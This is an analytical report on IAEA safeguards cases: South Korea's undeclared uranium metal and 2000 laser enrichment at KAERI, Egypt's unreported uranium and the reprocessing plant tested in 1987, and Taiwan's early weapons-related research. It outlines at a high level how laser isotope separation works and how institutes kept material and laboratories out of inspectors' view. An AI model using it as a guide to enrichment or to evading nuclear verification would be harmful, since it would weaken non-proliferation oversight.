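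Under safeguards, the purity of the uranium determined when South Korea had to start accounting for it. The uranium came from imported phosphate ore processed at a chemical plant in Ulsan. The IAEA was still assessing whether it had been pure enough for fuel or enrichment before KAERI turned it into metal. South Korea had to report the metal in any case, but its duty would have begun earlier if the uranium was already that pure. The government said the metal was left over from making fuel for the Wolsong power station. If the same purified uranium was good enough for Wolsong, South Korea should have been accounting for it before it was made into metal.

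The IAEA verified 133 kg of remaining metal, and South Korea said that 3.5 kg had gone into the laser experiments, which leaves 17.5 kg unaccounted for. Using slightly different figures, 이 arrived at 12.5 kg and called it the biggest mystery of the affair. Ordinary processing losses may account for the difference, and South Korea reported relatively high losses in purification and metal production. But nobody could test those losses because the laboratories no longer existed. South Korea's records agreed with its declaration, but this offers only limited reassurance because South Korea supplied both.

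South Korea said that another batch, about 25 kg of uranium in yellowcake, a concentrate from ore processing, came from a former coal mine at Goesan. But the IAEA's samples showed depleted uranium, which does not occur naturally. Somebody had mixed or mislabelled the materials, or the account of their origin was wrong. South Korea sent more information on 8 November, three days before ElBaradei's report, but the discrepancy was still unresolved then.

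Depleted uranium had received little attention in South Korea for years. In 1979 the country used its right to exempt about 9,500 kg of it from safeguards, according to the NRC. 박, 민 and colleagues at KAERI (2004) write in *추가의정서 발효에 따른 DU 조사사업의 방향과 의미*, a conference paper on a new national survey of the material, that the IAEA did not ask for detailed information before 2000 and that no accurate survey existed. They also acknowledge errors in how South Korea had applied the exemptions.

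The same paper gives a reason to think the government knew about some of the metal production at KAERI. South Korea imported around 200 tonnes of depleted uranium in the 1980s, partly for military use, and in 1999 KAERI held 3.8 tonnes of the metal. An article by the Pulitzer Center lists experiments with depleted uranium weapons from 1983 to 1987. These are not nuclear weapons and use the metal for its density. This evidence does not prove that the third laboratory worked for the military, or that anyone who knew about the depleted metal also knew about the natural metal. But some officials outside KAERI probably knew that the institute could make uranium metal.

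In 1982 the NRC staff wrote that KAERI's uranium ore processing facility came before the starting point of safeguards, and so was outside them. The IAEA later named the "Uranium Ore Processing Facility" as the place where KAERI made depleted uranium metal. If this was the same plant, South Korea had to describe the work to inspectors, but they had no reason to visit the building where KAERI did it.

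### An enrichment test found through public information

The last of the older cases involved only 700 g of natural uranium oxide powder. From 1979 to 1981, South Korean scientists tested a chemical exchange process that used ion exchange columns, to see if it could produce uranium with 3 per cent uranium-235 for power reactors. According to South Korea, the process yielded a very small quantity of uranium with 0.72 per cent uranium-235, barely above the natural level of 0.711 per cent. Staff dismantled the equipment in 1982.

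South Korea told the IAEA that the powder had been under safeguards. An inspector could therefore have found it correctly entered in the inventory without learning of the undeclared attempt to enrich it. The change in enrichment was so small that even measuring the powder might have revealed nothing unusual.

South Korea left the test out of its August declaration and added it on 21 October 2004, after the IAEA asked about it based on open sources. Inspectors took wipe samples from the room two weeks later. ElBaradei did not identify the sources, but since they were public, South Korea's own safeguards officials could have found them too.

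## South Korea: the laser enrichment experiments of 2000 and how the government learned of them

On 23 August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at KAERI had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. The government said it had found out only that June. Because the work was recent and the IAEA had twice asked to visit KAERI's laser centre before the disclosure, the case is a good test of a government's claim that it did not know what its own institute was doing.

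### From evaporating uranium to enriching it

KAERI used atomic vapour laser isotope separation. Scientists heat uranium metal until it evaporates, then shine lasers through the vapour. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 atoms absorb slightly different wavelengths, so a tuned laser can strip electrons from uranium-235 atoms but not from uranium-238 atoms. The stripped atoms carry an electric charge, which draws them to a collector plate. The method works on other elements with other wavelengths. Kang and colleagues write that KAERI's original aim was to separate gadolinium-157, which absorbs neutrons, from other kinds of gadolinium.

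To enrich uranium this way, scientists must first learn to evaporate the metal and measure which wavelengths its atoms absorb (spectroscopy). According to the IAEA, KAERI tested evaporation in 1993 and 1994, did spectroscopy from 1994 to 1996 and separated isotopes in 2000. South Korea dated its first uranium spectroscopy earlier, to 1990. The agency counted at least ten related experiments between 1993 and 2000, involving about 14 KAERI scientists. South Korea said that only KAERI's president had authorised the experiments.

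Foreign governments had known for decades about South Korea's interest in lasers. Kerr reported that in 1978 the CIA inferred from the country's purchases of laser systems that it had a "limited" isotope separation programme, but had no evidence of uranium experiments. *The South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Experience* (Gorwitz, 2004) described active research since the early 1980s, aimed at industrial, medical and civilian nuclear uses.

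South Korea declared that the 2000 experiments used 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal and produced 200 mg of enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of 10.2 per cent and a maximum of 77 per cent. The product therefore contained about 20 mg of uranium-235, less than a millionth of a significant quantity. At most about 25 mg of the product could have reached 77 per cent, assuming that none of the rest had a lower proportion of uranium-235 than natural uranium. The IAEA modelled the equipment on a computer and found the declared enrichment levels consistent with its design. The agency's preliminary analysis of the product also gave an average of about 10 per cent.

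The IAEA's report gives two sets of dates for the enrichment. South Korea declared three experiments between January and February 2000, but the agency's own assessment places them in January, February and May. The agency did not explain the difference. Neither version fits the science ministry's first public account. According to Cheon's *Toward Greater Transparency in Non-Nuclear Policy*, a study from a research institute in Seoul, the ministry described a one-off experiment.

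### Exempted uranium and undeclared uranium

KAERI used depleted uranium exempt from safeguards for the evaporation test. Depleted uranium evaporates in much the same way as natural uranium, so it was suitable for practice. For spectroscopy, KAERI used exempted depleted uranium and imported natural uranium metal. For the enrichment itself, the scientists used natural uranium metal from the 154 kg that KAERI had produced in the 1980s and South Korea had never declared.

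The IAEA concluded that South Korea should have reported both the depleted and the natural uranium metal, and the changes to its inventory. It should also have declared the facilities and supplied their design information. On this reading, an exemption for a stock of depleted uranium does not cover using it to develop enrichment.

Ordinary accounting was unlikely to expose the work, because the 3.5 kg came from undeclared uranium metal. The plutonium experiment had used declared uranium, so hiding it required a false entry, but the 2000 experiments could be hidden by not reporting the material at all. The IAEA would have learned far more from a description of the laser laboratory as a place for enriching uranium than from any entry for the material.

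### Two refusals and a 180-day deadline

By late 2002 the IAEA wanted to see KAERI's Laser Technology R&D Centre in Daejeon. Its report does not give the reason.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 June 1999 | South Korea signed the additional protocol |
| January to February or May 2000 | KAERI enriched uranium |
| 10 December 2002 | The IAEA asked to visit the laser centre, and South Korea refused |
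| 1 April 2003 | The IAEA asked again, and South Korea refused again |
| 19 February 2004 | The protocol entered into force |
| March 2004 | South Korea allowed a visit but no environmental sampling |
| June 2004 | The government learned of the enrichment, by its own account |
| 23 August 2004 | South Korea told the IAEA |
| 30 August to 4 September 2004 | Inspectors visited KAERI and other sites to check the disclosure |

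The IAEA had asked for the 2002 and 2003 visits as a "transparency measure", so it relied on South Korea's goodwill. South Korea had declared no nuclear material in the laser programme, so a routine inspection would have had nothing to check. A South Korean embassy official told Kerr that the country did not have to allow such inspections before it ratified the protocol, which was probably correct for the visits the IAEA had requested. The IAEA could have sought a special inspection, but that would have meant formally challenging South Korea's information, and the agency had announced no physical evidence of laser enrichment.

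The protocol changed this in stages. Inspectors gained access to the centre within weeks of its taking effect, but South Korea still refused to let them take samples, saying they could do so only after it had submitted its declaration under the protocol. It also kept saying that the laser programme used no nuclear material. That was false, and the government has not disputed this since August 2004.

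South Korea's 180-day period for submitting the declaration ended on 17 August, the date that Kang and colleagues give for the ministry's report to Vienna. In its first public statement, *IAEA Inspection Team Conducting Investigation in South Korea*, the IAEA (2004) said instead that South Korea had disclosed the enrichment on 23 August, during discussions about the declaration. The IAEA's date is safer to use because the agency received the information.

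According to Kang and colleagues, the prospect of sampling led KAERI to confess to the ministry in late June, because the institute worried that it could not keep the experiments secret under the protocol. A diplomat explained South Korea's disclosure similarly, telling the Los Angeles Times (2004) that the IAEA had long asked about the site and that the South Koreans probably realised inspectors would find out. KAERI had good reason to worry, because sampling had already exposed its plutonium experiment.

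The protocol thus exposed the enrichment before anyone had analysed a sample from the laser equipment, but it took years to do so. South Korea signed it about seven months before the first enrichment run, so KAERI could have foreseen wider inspections and went ahead anyway. The protocol took effect four years after that run, and KAERI had dismantled the equipment by the time South Korea disclosed the experiments.

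### What the ministry knew, and what it could have asked

South Korea told the IAEA that the government had neither known about the experiments nor authorised them, and foreign ministry officials said that the tests were not "government-sanctioned". But *Tensions Build as South Korea's Nuclear Research is Made Public* (La Rocque, 2004) reports that Chang In-soon, the president of KAERI, a state institute, had personally authorised the enrichment. Both accounts can be true if "the government" excludes state institutes and the president of one can approve nuclear experiments without telling a ministry.

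The distinction did not affect South Korea's duty to report. Kang and colleagues argue that the science ministry breached the safeguards agreement because it did not know about the work. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, an unnamed South Korean official told reporters on 8 September that South Korea should have reported the test beforehand because it used nuclear material. The official would not say whether the test violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

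Chang called the enrichment an "academic exercise". He also told the Associated Press that one test or ten made little difference to a scientist, the Sun Journal reported. Curiosity could explain why someone with a working laser system would try it on uranium, but it is a weaker explanation for a series that began with evaporation tests seven years earlier. In September 2004 the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun cited reports of experiments in the 1990s to argue that the work had been planned over a long period, according to The Japan Times Weekly (2004). The IAEA's findings in November support that argument over the early view of Kang and colleagues that KAERI had enriched uranium without specific planning.

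Chang's public statements were not always reliable either. He told the Washington Post on 8 September that none of the uranium was enriched much above the average. But according to the IAEA, South Korea had reported the 77 per cent figure to the agency more than two weeks earlier.

None of this shows that the ministry knew about the enrichment. Kang and colleagues write that KAERI hid it from the ministry until late June 2004, apparently believing it could because the amount was so small. On that account, the institute deceived both its supervisors and the IAEA. Kang and colleagues compare South Korea's regulation of its nuclear establishment to its poor regulation of the financial sector.

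A diplomatic source in Vienna was more suspicious, telling the Arms Control Association that higher-level officials were likely aware of the work. The source pointed to the 14 government scientists involved, the expensive equipment and earlier attempts to deceive the agency. It is hard for 14 people to keep a secret, but they all worked at KAERI, and the number covers seven years of experiments. KAERI also used the same kind of equipment to separate gadolinium and other non-nuclear materials, so a ministry could have paid for the lasers without knowing that they were used on uranium.

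La Rocque reported that Paul Leventhal of the Nuclear Control Institute, an American advocacy group, saw no commercial use for the technology and inferred a military purpose. But KAERI had a civilian use for the lasers, which weakens his argument. The uranium work is harder to explain as part of a project on non-nuclear isotopes, but an institute can want to master enrichment for reactor fuel, or to keep up with other countries, without a government decision to build weapons.

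The refused visits are the best evidence against the official account, because the state itself refused them. The ministry may have relied on KAERI's assurances, or may have wanted to protect commercially valuable laser research. But it repeatedly told the IAEA that the programme used no nuclear material. It could have questioned the scientists and checked the laboratory first, and the IAEA's earlier questions about plutonium had given the ministry a reason to distrust KAERI.

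The ministry probably did not know about the enrichment in 2000, or at least nobody has produced evidence that it did. Its ignorance in 2003 is much harder to excuse. Officials could have found out by then, but the government instead kept the inspectors away from the people and equipment that could have revealed the enrichment.

### Serious concern, but no referral

ElBaradei's report in November 2004 found that South Korea had failed to report the uranium used in the laser experiments, the enriched product and the design of the enrichment facilities. By then, South Korea had filed the missing inventory change reports and given inspectors access to sites and people. The IAEA was still seeking operating records for the spectroscopy, studying foreign assistance to the laser programme and investigating South Korea's claim about who had authorised the work.

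The Board finished its discussion on 26 November with a conclusion issued by its chair, Ingrid Hall of Canada, and published in *IAEA Board Concludes Consideration of Safeguards in South Korea* (IAEA, 2004). The Board considered the failure to report the work to be "of serious concern", but noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing indicated that the experiments had continued. It welcomed South Korea's cooperation and corrective actions, and said the case showed that the additional protocol was useful.

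The conclusion did not use the word "non-compliance" or mention the dispute over what the government had known, and the Board did not refer the case to the Security Council. South Korea had lobbied hard against a referral, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004), and its officials were pleased with the result. Critics later accused the Board of a double standard, for example in Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009).

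The IAEA took almost four years from the first disclosure to close the case. In June 2008, the agency said in its safeguards summary for 2007 that it had found "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities" in South Korea, according to the Arms Control Association. The agency also said it had clarified all issues about the past undeclared work, according to Global Issues, which complained that the agency had not explained the enrichment.

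This was the IAEA's "broader conclusion", its finding that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, which it bases on both the safeguards agreement and the protocol. *Research on the IAEA State-Level Safeguards Approach in KAERI* records that South Korea moved to integrated safeguards on 1 July 2008. Under these, the IAEA combines its powers from both agreements and can usually reduce routine inspections. Because a broader conclusion is a judgement about material and activities, the IAEA can reach it without deciding which officials knew about an experiment eight years earlier.

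### Moving the accounting centre out of KAERI

In 2004 South Korea's science ministry relied on the Technology Center for Nuclear Control for technical support with safeguards. Cheon describes the centre as affiliated with KAERI and writes that critics had questioned its independence and neutrality. He does not say whom the centre reported to, but the ministry responded by creating a replacement outside the institute, which suggests that the centre had been part of KAERI.

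This arrangement made it hard for the centre to challenge KAERI. The institute's president had authorised the enrichment, so safeguards staff who discovered it would have had to report the head of the organisation their centre belonged to or was attached to. No public evidence shows that they discovered it. But the ministry had placed its nuclear-control experts close to the scientists it most needed to check, which may help explain why its assurances to the IAEA were wrong.

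The replacement, the National Nuclear Management and Control Agency, opened in October 2004, about two months after the disclosure. According to Cheon, its duties included:

- inspecting nuclear material and evaluating the results;
- developing ways to measure the material without damaging it;
- managing the information that South Korea reports under the additional protocol;
- running compulsory courses on nuclear controls for scientists and other workers.

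On 18 September the government had also announced four principles on the peaceful use of nuclear energy. It renounced nuclear weapons, promised openness and cooperation with the IAEA, and pledged to follow non-proliferation rules. The fourth principle was to expand civilian nuclear energy, based on the trust that the first three would earn.

The American broadcaster VOA reported that ElBaradei cited the new accounting body and the training among South Korea's corrective measures. Training helps when a scientist does not realise that an experiment must be reported. It would have helped less with the laser work, which KAERI hid from the ministry because it thought it would not be caught. Independent inspections address concealment more directly, provided that inspectors can enter a laboratory even when its managers say it contains no nuclear material.

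The 2004 reform did not separate the control agency from the science ministry, which the agency was created to support. The agency's present successor is the Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control (KINAC). A directory by RCARO, the office of a regional agreement on nuclear cooperation, lists KINAC as a regulatory body and KAERI as a research organisation. South Korea now also has a Nuclear Safety and Security Commission separate from the science ministry.

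### New talks on enrichment

South Korea is now seeking wider rights to do openly some of what KAERI did in secret. In November 2025 the United States agreed to support a process that could lead to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. In January 2026 the South Korean government set up a task force to prepare for the talks, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't launches consultative body on uranium, nuclear rights ahead of U.S. negotiations* (2026). KAERI and KINAC are separate members of the task force. KINAC is therefore helping to plan for activities whose material it may later have to control, but the government also needs its expertise to design credible safeguards.

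Under its current agreement with the United States, South Korea may enrich uranium only to below 20 per cent, and only after consultations and written consent. It has never asked to do so. The two governments first met on the subject on 2 and 3 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks*. At a briefing in Seoul after the meeting, an American official saw opportunities for cooperation but said many issues remained, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*. By July progress was much slower than expected, according to 유 (2026), in *난항 겪는 '한·미 원자력 협상'...신뢰 회복이 관건*, whose headline called restoring trust the key.

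The Korea JoongAng Daily reports a general reluctance in Washington on non-proliferation grounds, including from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who resisted the wording on enrichment and reprocessing in the 2025 document. Neither that article nor the Straits Times one mentions the experiments of 2000, so they are not evidence that the experiments are delaying the talks.

South Korea also plans to build nuclear-powered submarines, which need a separate agreement with the United States because they use nuclear material for a military purpose. On 19 November 2026 a South Korean foreign ministry official told reporters that the IAEA had assessed the country's cooperation positively in its first report on the project. The official said the agency had also confirmed that South Korea had met its reporting obligations under the safeguards agreement and the additional protocol (Jung, 2026,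 *IAEA gives positive assessment of S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project*).

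## Egypt: published research that never entered the national books

Egyptian scientists published some of the work their country failed to report to the IAEA. In September 2004, a month after South Korea disclosed its laser experiments, the agency asked Egypt about undeclared nuclear activities. According to the Arms Control Association, the inquiry began with papers by current and former officials of the Egyptian Atomic Energy Authority (AEA), the state's nuclear research body.

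The IAEA, quoted in Goldschmidt (2009), *The IAEA Reports on Egypt*, also named the AEA as Egypt's national system for nuclear material accounting. The published research was therefore the work of current or former staff of the organisation that was supposed to report their uranium to the IAEA.

IAEA inspectors visited Egypt's nuclear facilities several times after September 2004. ElBaradei, who is Egyptian, alluded to the inquiry when he addressed the Board in November and reported on it on 14 February 2005. He found gaps in the first inventory, in the reporting of later experiments and in the descriptions of facilities.

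### What Egypt left out

Egypt's safeguards agreement entered into force on 30 June 1982, according to the IAEA's legal fact sheet *Egypt, Arab Republic of*. Under the model's timetable, the first inventory had to describe what the country held that day. Egypt left out 67 kg of imported uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kg of uranium metal, 9.5 kg of imported thorium compounds and some unirradiated fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 per cent. It also left out small amounts of uranium compounds that its own scientists had made.

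Uranium tetrafluoride is one chemical step short of uranium hexafluoride, the usual feed for enrichment plants. The 67 kg contained about 51 kg of uranium. If that was natural uranium, it was about half a per cent of a significant quantity. Egypt could probably have had most of its missing material exempted, but it would have had to ask the IAEA, which would then have learned that the material existed.

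Before 1982, Egyptian scientists had also converted uranium from one compound to another and dissolved some of the fuel rods in experiments related to plutonium separation. Egypt did not have to report those experiments, but it did have to report the leftover material, which it omitted from the accounts for 22 years.

The later experiments used far less material. ElBaradei counted 16 between 1990 and 2003 in which scientists irradiated natural uranium, about 1.4 g in total, in Egypt's two research reactors. They also irradiated thorium, which can turn into uranium-233, another possible weapon material. Staff dissolved the irradiated samples in three laboratories but did not extract any uranium or plutonium, according to the report.

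These amounts have no military value. Even if all 1.4 g had become plutonium, which no reactor could achieve, it would have been about 1/5,700 of a significant quantity. Such experiments can also produce medical radioisotopes. But both reactors were under safeguards throughout, and putting undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor is the IAEA's own textbook example of misuse.

Egypt said it had done similar experiments between 1982 and 1988, and others before that, but could not find the documents. Without them, nobody can say how much uranium the whole programme used.

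Egypt's pilot reprocessing plant is harder to dismiss as routine science. Egypt hired a foreign company in the late 1970s to build it for experiments in separating plutonium and uranium from irradiated reactor fuel. The AEA tested the plant in 1987 with uranium or other nuclear material produced in Egypt, and declared neither the tests nor the material. Egypt could not complete the plant and later used it for an unrelated project. It may be the installation that a diplomat described to SpaceWar as French "hot laboratories" from the early 1980s, suitable for separating plutonium on a laboratory scale.

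Egypt had not given the IAEA design information for this plant or for a new building that was still under construction in 2005. Staff were to use the building to separate radioisotopes from enriched uranium irradiated in one of the reactors. ElBaradei said that Egypt should have told the agency about the building in 1997, when it decided to construct it. The purpose was ordinary, but the chemistry resembles reprocessing because both start by dissolving irradiated uranium behind shielding.

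### How a published experiment can go unreported

Nothing connects a journal article to an inventory report. A journal's referees check the chemistry and have no reason to ask whether the uranium was declared to the IAEA. If nobody enters the uranium in the national accounts, a scientist can publish work on it for decades without the accounts showing anything wrong, unless the people who keep them also read the journals.

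A foreign chemist who read about a dissolved uranium sample could not tell whether Egypt had declared it, because states' nuclear inventories are not public. Only the IAEA and the Egyptian authorities could compare the papers with the declarations. Egypt said in a press statement of 25 January 2005, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 1 February 2005 from the Permanent Mission* (2005), that its scientists had regularly published the research in Egyptian and international journals. If so, the IAEA had also overlooked it for years.

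Publication is decent evidence that the scientists were not hiding their work. At Pitesti and in Seoul, the people who separated plutonium kept quiet about it. But Egypt's claim covered research experiments and their results, which doesn't show that anyone had published the 1987 tests or the size of the uranium stock.

Besides the papers, the IAEA had environmental samples from Egyptian hot cells that contained traces of nuclear material. It asked Egypt about them in 2001. Egypt replied in 2003 that the traces came from contaminated reactor water, and the agency was still checking that explanation when ElBaradei reported in 2005.

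Searching the literature costs much less than inspecting a country, and here it exposed material that more than twenty years of inspections had missed. It works best when scientists think they have nothing to hide. A search of Korean journals might well have turned up KAERI's laser research, but it would hardly have revealed an enrichment experiment that the institute was concealing from its own ministry.

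### Small quantities and a bench-scale plant

In a press statement, Egypt blamed "differing interpretations" of its safeguards duties for its failure to report some experiments properly and on time. According to the version the IAEA circulated, these differences mainly concerned changes in the safeguards system since the mid-1990s. Egypt added that most of the activities were old and that all were consistent with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

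In its more detailed defence, which ElBaradei summarised for the Board, Egypt argued that the rules on small quantities used in research were unclear. It also said it had not considered the pilot plant a "facility" in the safeguards sense, because the plant was only bench-scale.

ElBaradei accepted neither point as a reason for not reporting. He listed the material and the plant among the things Egypt had failed to declare, and called the failures "a matter of concern". He had used the stronger phrase "serious concern" about South Korea. He also credited Egypt with cooperating and said the findings so far were consistent with its account. Shortly before the Board met, he told reporters that Egypt's failure to report was regrettable but that the agency had seen no proliferation concern, according to an IAEA transcript.

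Egypt's argument about small quantities is weak. The 1972 model agreement already required states to request exemptions, so changes in the 1990s cannot explain omissions from an inventory due in 1982. A researcher might not know that a tenth of a gram counts, but it is harder to believe that the authority responsible for the accounts didn't know. The undeclared material also included 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride, which is more than a trace quantity.

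The bench-scale argument is better because the definition of a facility sets no minimum size. But Egypt had commissioned a plant from a foreign company for work on irradiated fuel, which is hard to call bench-scale. Even if the plant was too small to be a facility, Egypt had to report the material used to test it. The mid-1990s defence applies only to the unfinished isotope building, and the IAEA expected to be told of a decision to build years before any nuclear material arrived. The model agreement calls for design information "as early as possible", which a government could read less strictly than the IAEA did.

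There was little evidence of a weapons programme. According to the Arms Control Association, Egypt had explored nuclear weapons in the 1960s but made limited progress, and in 2005 it had no reprocessing or enrichment facility. A diplomat told the association that the IAEA was checking whether Egypt had bought enrichment technology from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani nuclear official who supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. ElBaradei's report contained no evidence of such a purchase.

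### An accounting authority without the necessary powers

An important part of the explanation became public only in May 2009, when Reuters obtained the IAEA's safeguards report for 2008. The IAEA releases this annual report only if the Board decides to. According to its page on Egypt, the AEA told the IAEA in 2004 that it lacked the authority to control all nuclear material and activities in the country.

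Goldschmidt points out that neither ElBaradei's 2005 report nor Egypt's press statement mentioned the AEA's admitted lack of power. The press statement came close, saying that Egypt was drawing on the IAEA's expertise to strengthen the body responsible for the safeguards agreement, but that sounds like a need for training. Even a well-trained official who has no right to enter another ministry's laboratory has to report whatever its staff choose to tell him.

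A 2006 presidential decree strengthened the AEA's powers, according to *IAEA finds high-enriched uranium traces in Egypt*, a Reuters report carried by Al Arabiya. After October 2006, the AEA searched the whole country for nuclear material and found more unreported material, including several items of depleted uranium. Egypt had already handed over other unreported material between 2004 and 2006.

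The IAEA's page on Egypt did not give the quantities or locations. Depleted uranium often serves as radiation shielding, so some of the items may have been containers whose owners did not think of them as nuclear material. Still, the search found items that had been missing from the accounts since 1982, and it took place only after the AEA had raised its problem in Vienna and the president had signed a decree.

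Goldschmidt calls the AEA's lack of authority "an explanation but not an excuse", but it does not fully explain the undeclared experiments at Inshas, the research site north-east of Cairo. The AEA needed no decree to ask its own scientists what they were putting into the reactors there. More likely, its accounting staff did not know what their colleagues were doing, did not think it reportable, or could not make the research departments comply.

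The 2008 report nevertheless closed the questions raised in 2005. Egypt had supplied information about its past work, as well as design information for the radioisotope building and a "hydrometallurgy pilot plant", apparently the one tested in 1987. The agency judged Egypt's statements consistent with the inspectors' findings.

### Enriched particles at Inshas

The same page also reported a new finding that environmental samples taken at Inshas in 2007 and 2008 contained particles of both low and high enriched uranium. Egypt suggested that the particles had come in on contaminated containers used to transport radioisotopes. The IAEA had no evidence against this explanation, but had not identified the source.

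Press accounts differ on how highly enriched the uranium was. The Irish Times' *UN agency looks at Egyptian uranium traces* cites two diplomats who put it above 20 per cent but below the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons, a range that includes the fuel of many older research reactors. In 2010 the Associated Press described the particles as close to weapons level, according to Egypt Independent's *IAEA probes enriched uranium found in Egypt, says report*. Neither account gave a measurement, so the particles cannot be matched to a particular kind of fuel from the public record.

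Egypt's foreign ministry called the reports "erroneous and old", according to AFP (2009). NTI's *Egypt Nuclear Chronology* (2011) records that the AEA's chairman, Mohamed El-Qollali, said the IAEA had accepted the explanation about the containers. His statement went further than the IAEA's report, which said the inquiry would continue.

The case was still open in 2010, when the Associated Press saw excerpts from a document that an official from another country attributed to the AEA. The document urged Egypt to persuade the IAEA to close the case and asked whether it had been a mistake "not to report the activity". If genuine, that wording suggests Egypt had more to report than a contaminated container. But Egypt's envoy to the IAEA doubted that the document was real, the diplomat who vouched for it was anonymous, and the excerpts did not identify "the activity", which could have been the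 work already exposed in 2005. According to Egypt Independent, the AEA responded by denying that the IAEA had found enriched uranium at an Egyptian facility, but also called the particles found there useless and of little concern.

Goldschmidt was more troubled by how the IAEA had handled its findings. He argued that the agency should have reported the material found after October 2006 no later than its May 2007 safeguards report, and the first enriched particles no later than its May 2008 report. The Board learned of both only in 2009. He also objected to the agency's conclusion that all declared nuclear material in Egypt had remained in peaceful use. The conclusion was accurate, and the agency reached it for 69 other countries without an additional protocol, but readers could not learn from it that inspectors had found undeclared material.

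The late reporting mattered because the Board could not press Egypt on findings it had not seen. Egypt was a Board member from 2008 to 2010, and Goldschmidt expected governments that agreed with him to stay silent at the June 2009 meeting.

He wrote in June 2009 that nothing the IAEA had released gave grounds to conclude that Egypt had deliberately evaded its obligations or had a policy of concealment. The disputed document appeared later, but it contains too little evidence to overturn that judgement. Missing records and an accounting authority with too little power fit the known facts at least as well as a plan to deceive.

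### A new regulator under the same agreement

A law issued in March 2010 moved oversight of nuclear work in Egypt from the AEA to a new Egyptian Nuclear and Radiological Regulatory Authority, which monitors all nuclear facilities and activities. The law covers safety, security and safeguards. Egypt's account in the Nuclear Security Summit's *National Progress Report* describes the regulator as independent, with its own budget, and answerable to the prime minister. On paper, therefore, its inspectors do not work for the people they inspect. How closely they examine the AEA's laboratories depends on access and staffing, which the law alone cannot guarantee.

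*Egypt's Quest for a Nuclear Future* (Taha, 2021) reports that Egypt agreed in 2015 with the Russian state company Rosatom to build a nuclear power station on the north coast. The regulator will therefore have much more to watch than a few research laboratories. The power station's fuel will be easier to track than the gram samples at the Inshas research site, because it comes in large numbered assemblies from a supplier that also keeps records.

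Egypt still has no additional protocol. It had not signed one by 12 September 2025, according to the IAEA's *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025), and the agency's legal fact sheet, updated in 2026, lists only the 1982 agreement. Egypt's main reason for not signing in 2007 and 2008 was that Israel remained outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. NTI records that the United States, France and Canada made the protocol a condition of nuclear cooperation at the time, so Egypt considered Russia and China instead. In February 2008 it turned down an American nuclear energy partnership for the same reason.

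Egypt has since hardened its legal argument. On 4 May 2026 it told the treaty's review conference that any attempt to make the voluntary protocol mandatory would clearly violate the treaty, according to the United Nations' *(Main Committee II) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026), an automatic transcript. Libya, speaking for the Arab states, called joining the protocol a sovereign decision. South Korea, whose own secret work was revealed as its protocol took effect, urged every country to adopt one without delay. The conference ended without an agreed text, L'Orient Today reported.

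Egypt is right that the Additional Protocol is voluntary, but its 1982 safeguards agreement already required it to report the uranium, the thorium and the 1987 tests. A protocol would have given inspectors wider access at Inshas. Without one, the IAEA cannot draw the broader conclusion about Egypt that it reached for South Korea in 2008.

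## Taiwan: a research institute close to the military, 1969 to 1988

Between 1976 and 1988 the United States repeatedly made Taiwan stop nuclear work that looked like preparation for a bomb. Most of that work took place at the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), a state laboratory under military control. IAEA inspectors noticed some warning signs, but American diplomats and intelligence officers acted on them, mostly in secret.

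The public record therefore consists largely of American cables, some with whole passages blacked out. William Burr of the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, presented many of them in *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (1999) and *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (2007). The cables are good evidence of what American officials suspected and demanded, but much weaker evidence of what Taiwanese scientists did.

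### Safeguards for a list of items

In 1971 the People's Republic of China took over the Chinese seat at the United Nations. Taiwan, whose government called itself the Republic of China, also lost its place in the IAEA, but inspections continued under two agreements. The first, which the IAEA published in *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement Between the Agency and the Republic* (1969), had covered the Taiwan Research Reactor since October 1969. The IAEA, Taiwan and the United States signed the second on 6 December 1971 to replace a similar agreement from 1964.

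*The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (IAEA, 1972) sets out the 1971 terms for Taiwan. They were narrower than those for Romania, South Korea and Egypt, whose agreements covered all nuclear material in the country. Taiwan's agreement covered the items on a list that the IAEA kept. The list included equipment, facilities and material from the United States, the plutonium that Taiwan made with them, and any other nuclear material it used in them. It also included any other building while that building held listed equipment or material. Taiwan promised not to use anything on the list for a military purpose. But this agreement did not require Taiwan to tell the IAEA about a laboratory that it built from its own parts and in which it used only its own uranium.

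The United States suspended its own right to inspect an item only while that item was on the IAEA's list. If the agency could no longer inspect the item, the item came off the list and the United States regained its right. This was a sensible precaution, because after 1971 the agency was under pressure to end its remaining contacts with Taiwan.

NTI writes that Taiwan also promised in the 1971 agreement to keep abiding by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the agreement's text does not mention the treaty. A better basis for the claim is a confidential assurance that American officials drafted in 1978, in which Taiwan was to declare itself bound by the treaty and by its secret understandings with Washington.

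### INER, Chungshan and the Canadian reactor

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, and Taiwan started its own weapons programme soon after, according to the Taipei Times (1999). In June 1966 Hsu Cho-yun, a history professor with good contacts among security officials, told the US embassy that President Chiang Kai-shek was driving the effort and that the Chungshan Institute of Science and Technology, a research body under the defence ministry, was doing the work.

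A vice minister of defence thought the project impractical, but Chiang insisted on it. In *A Footnote to the History of Our Country's "Nuclear Energy" Policies*, the physicist Ta-you Wu (1988) recalled giving Chiang an evaluation of a nuclear energy plan in the summer of 1967. Burr believes Wu persuaded Chiang to drop the purchase of a West German reactor because of the cost and the likely clash with Washington.

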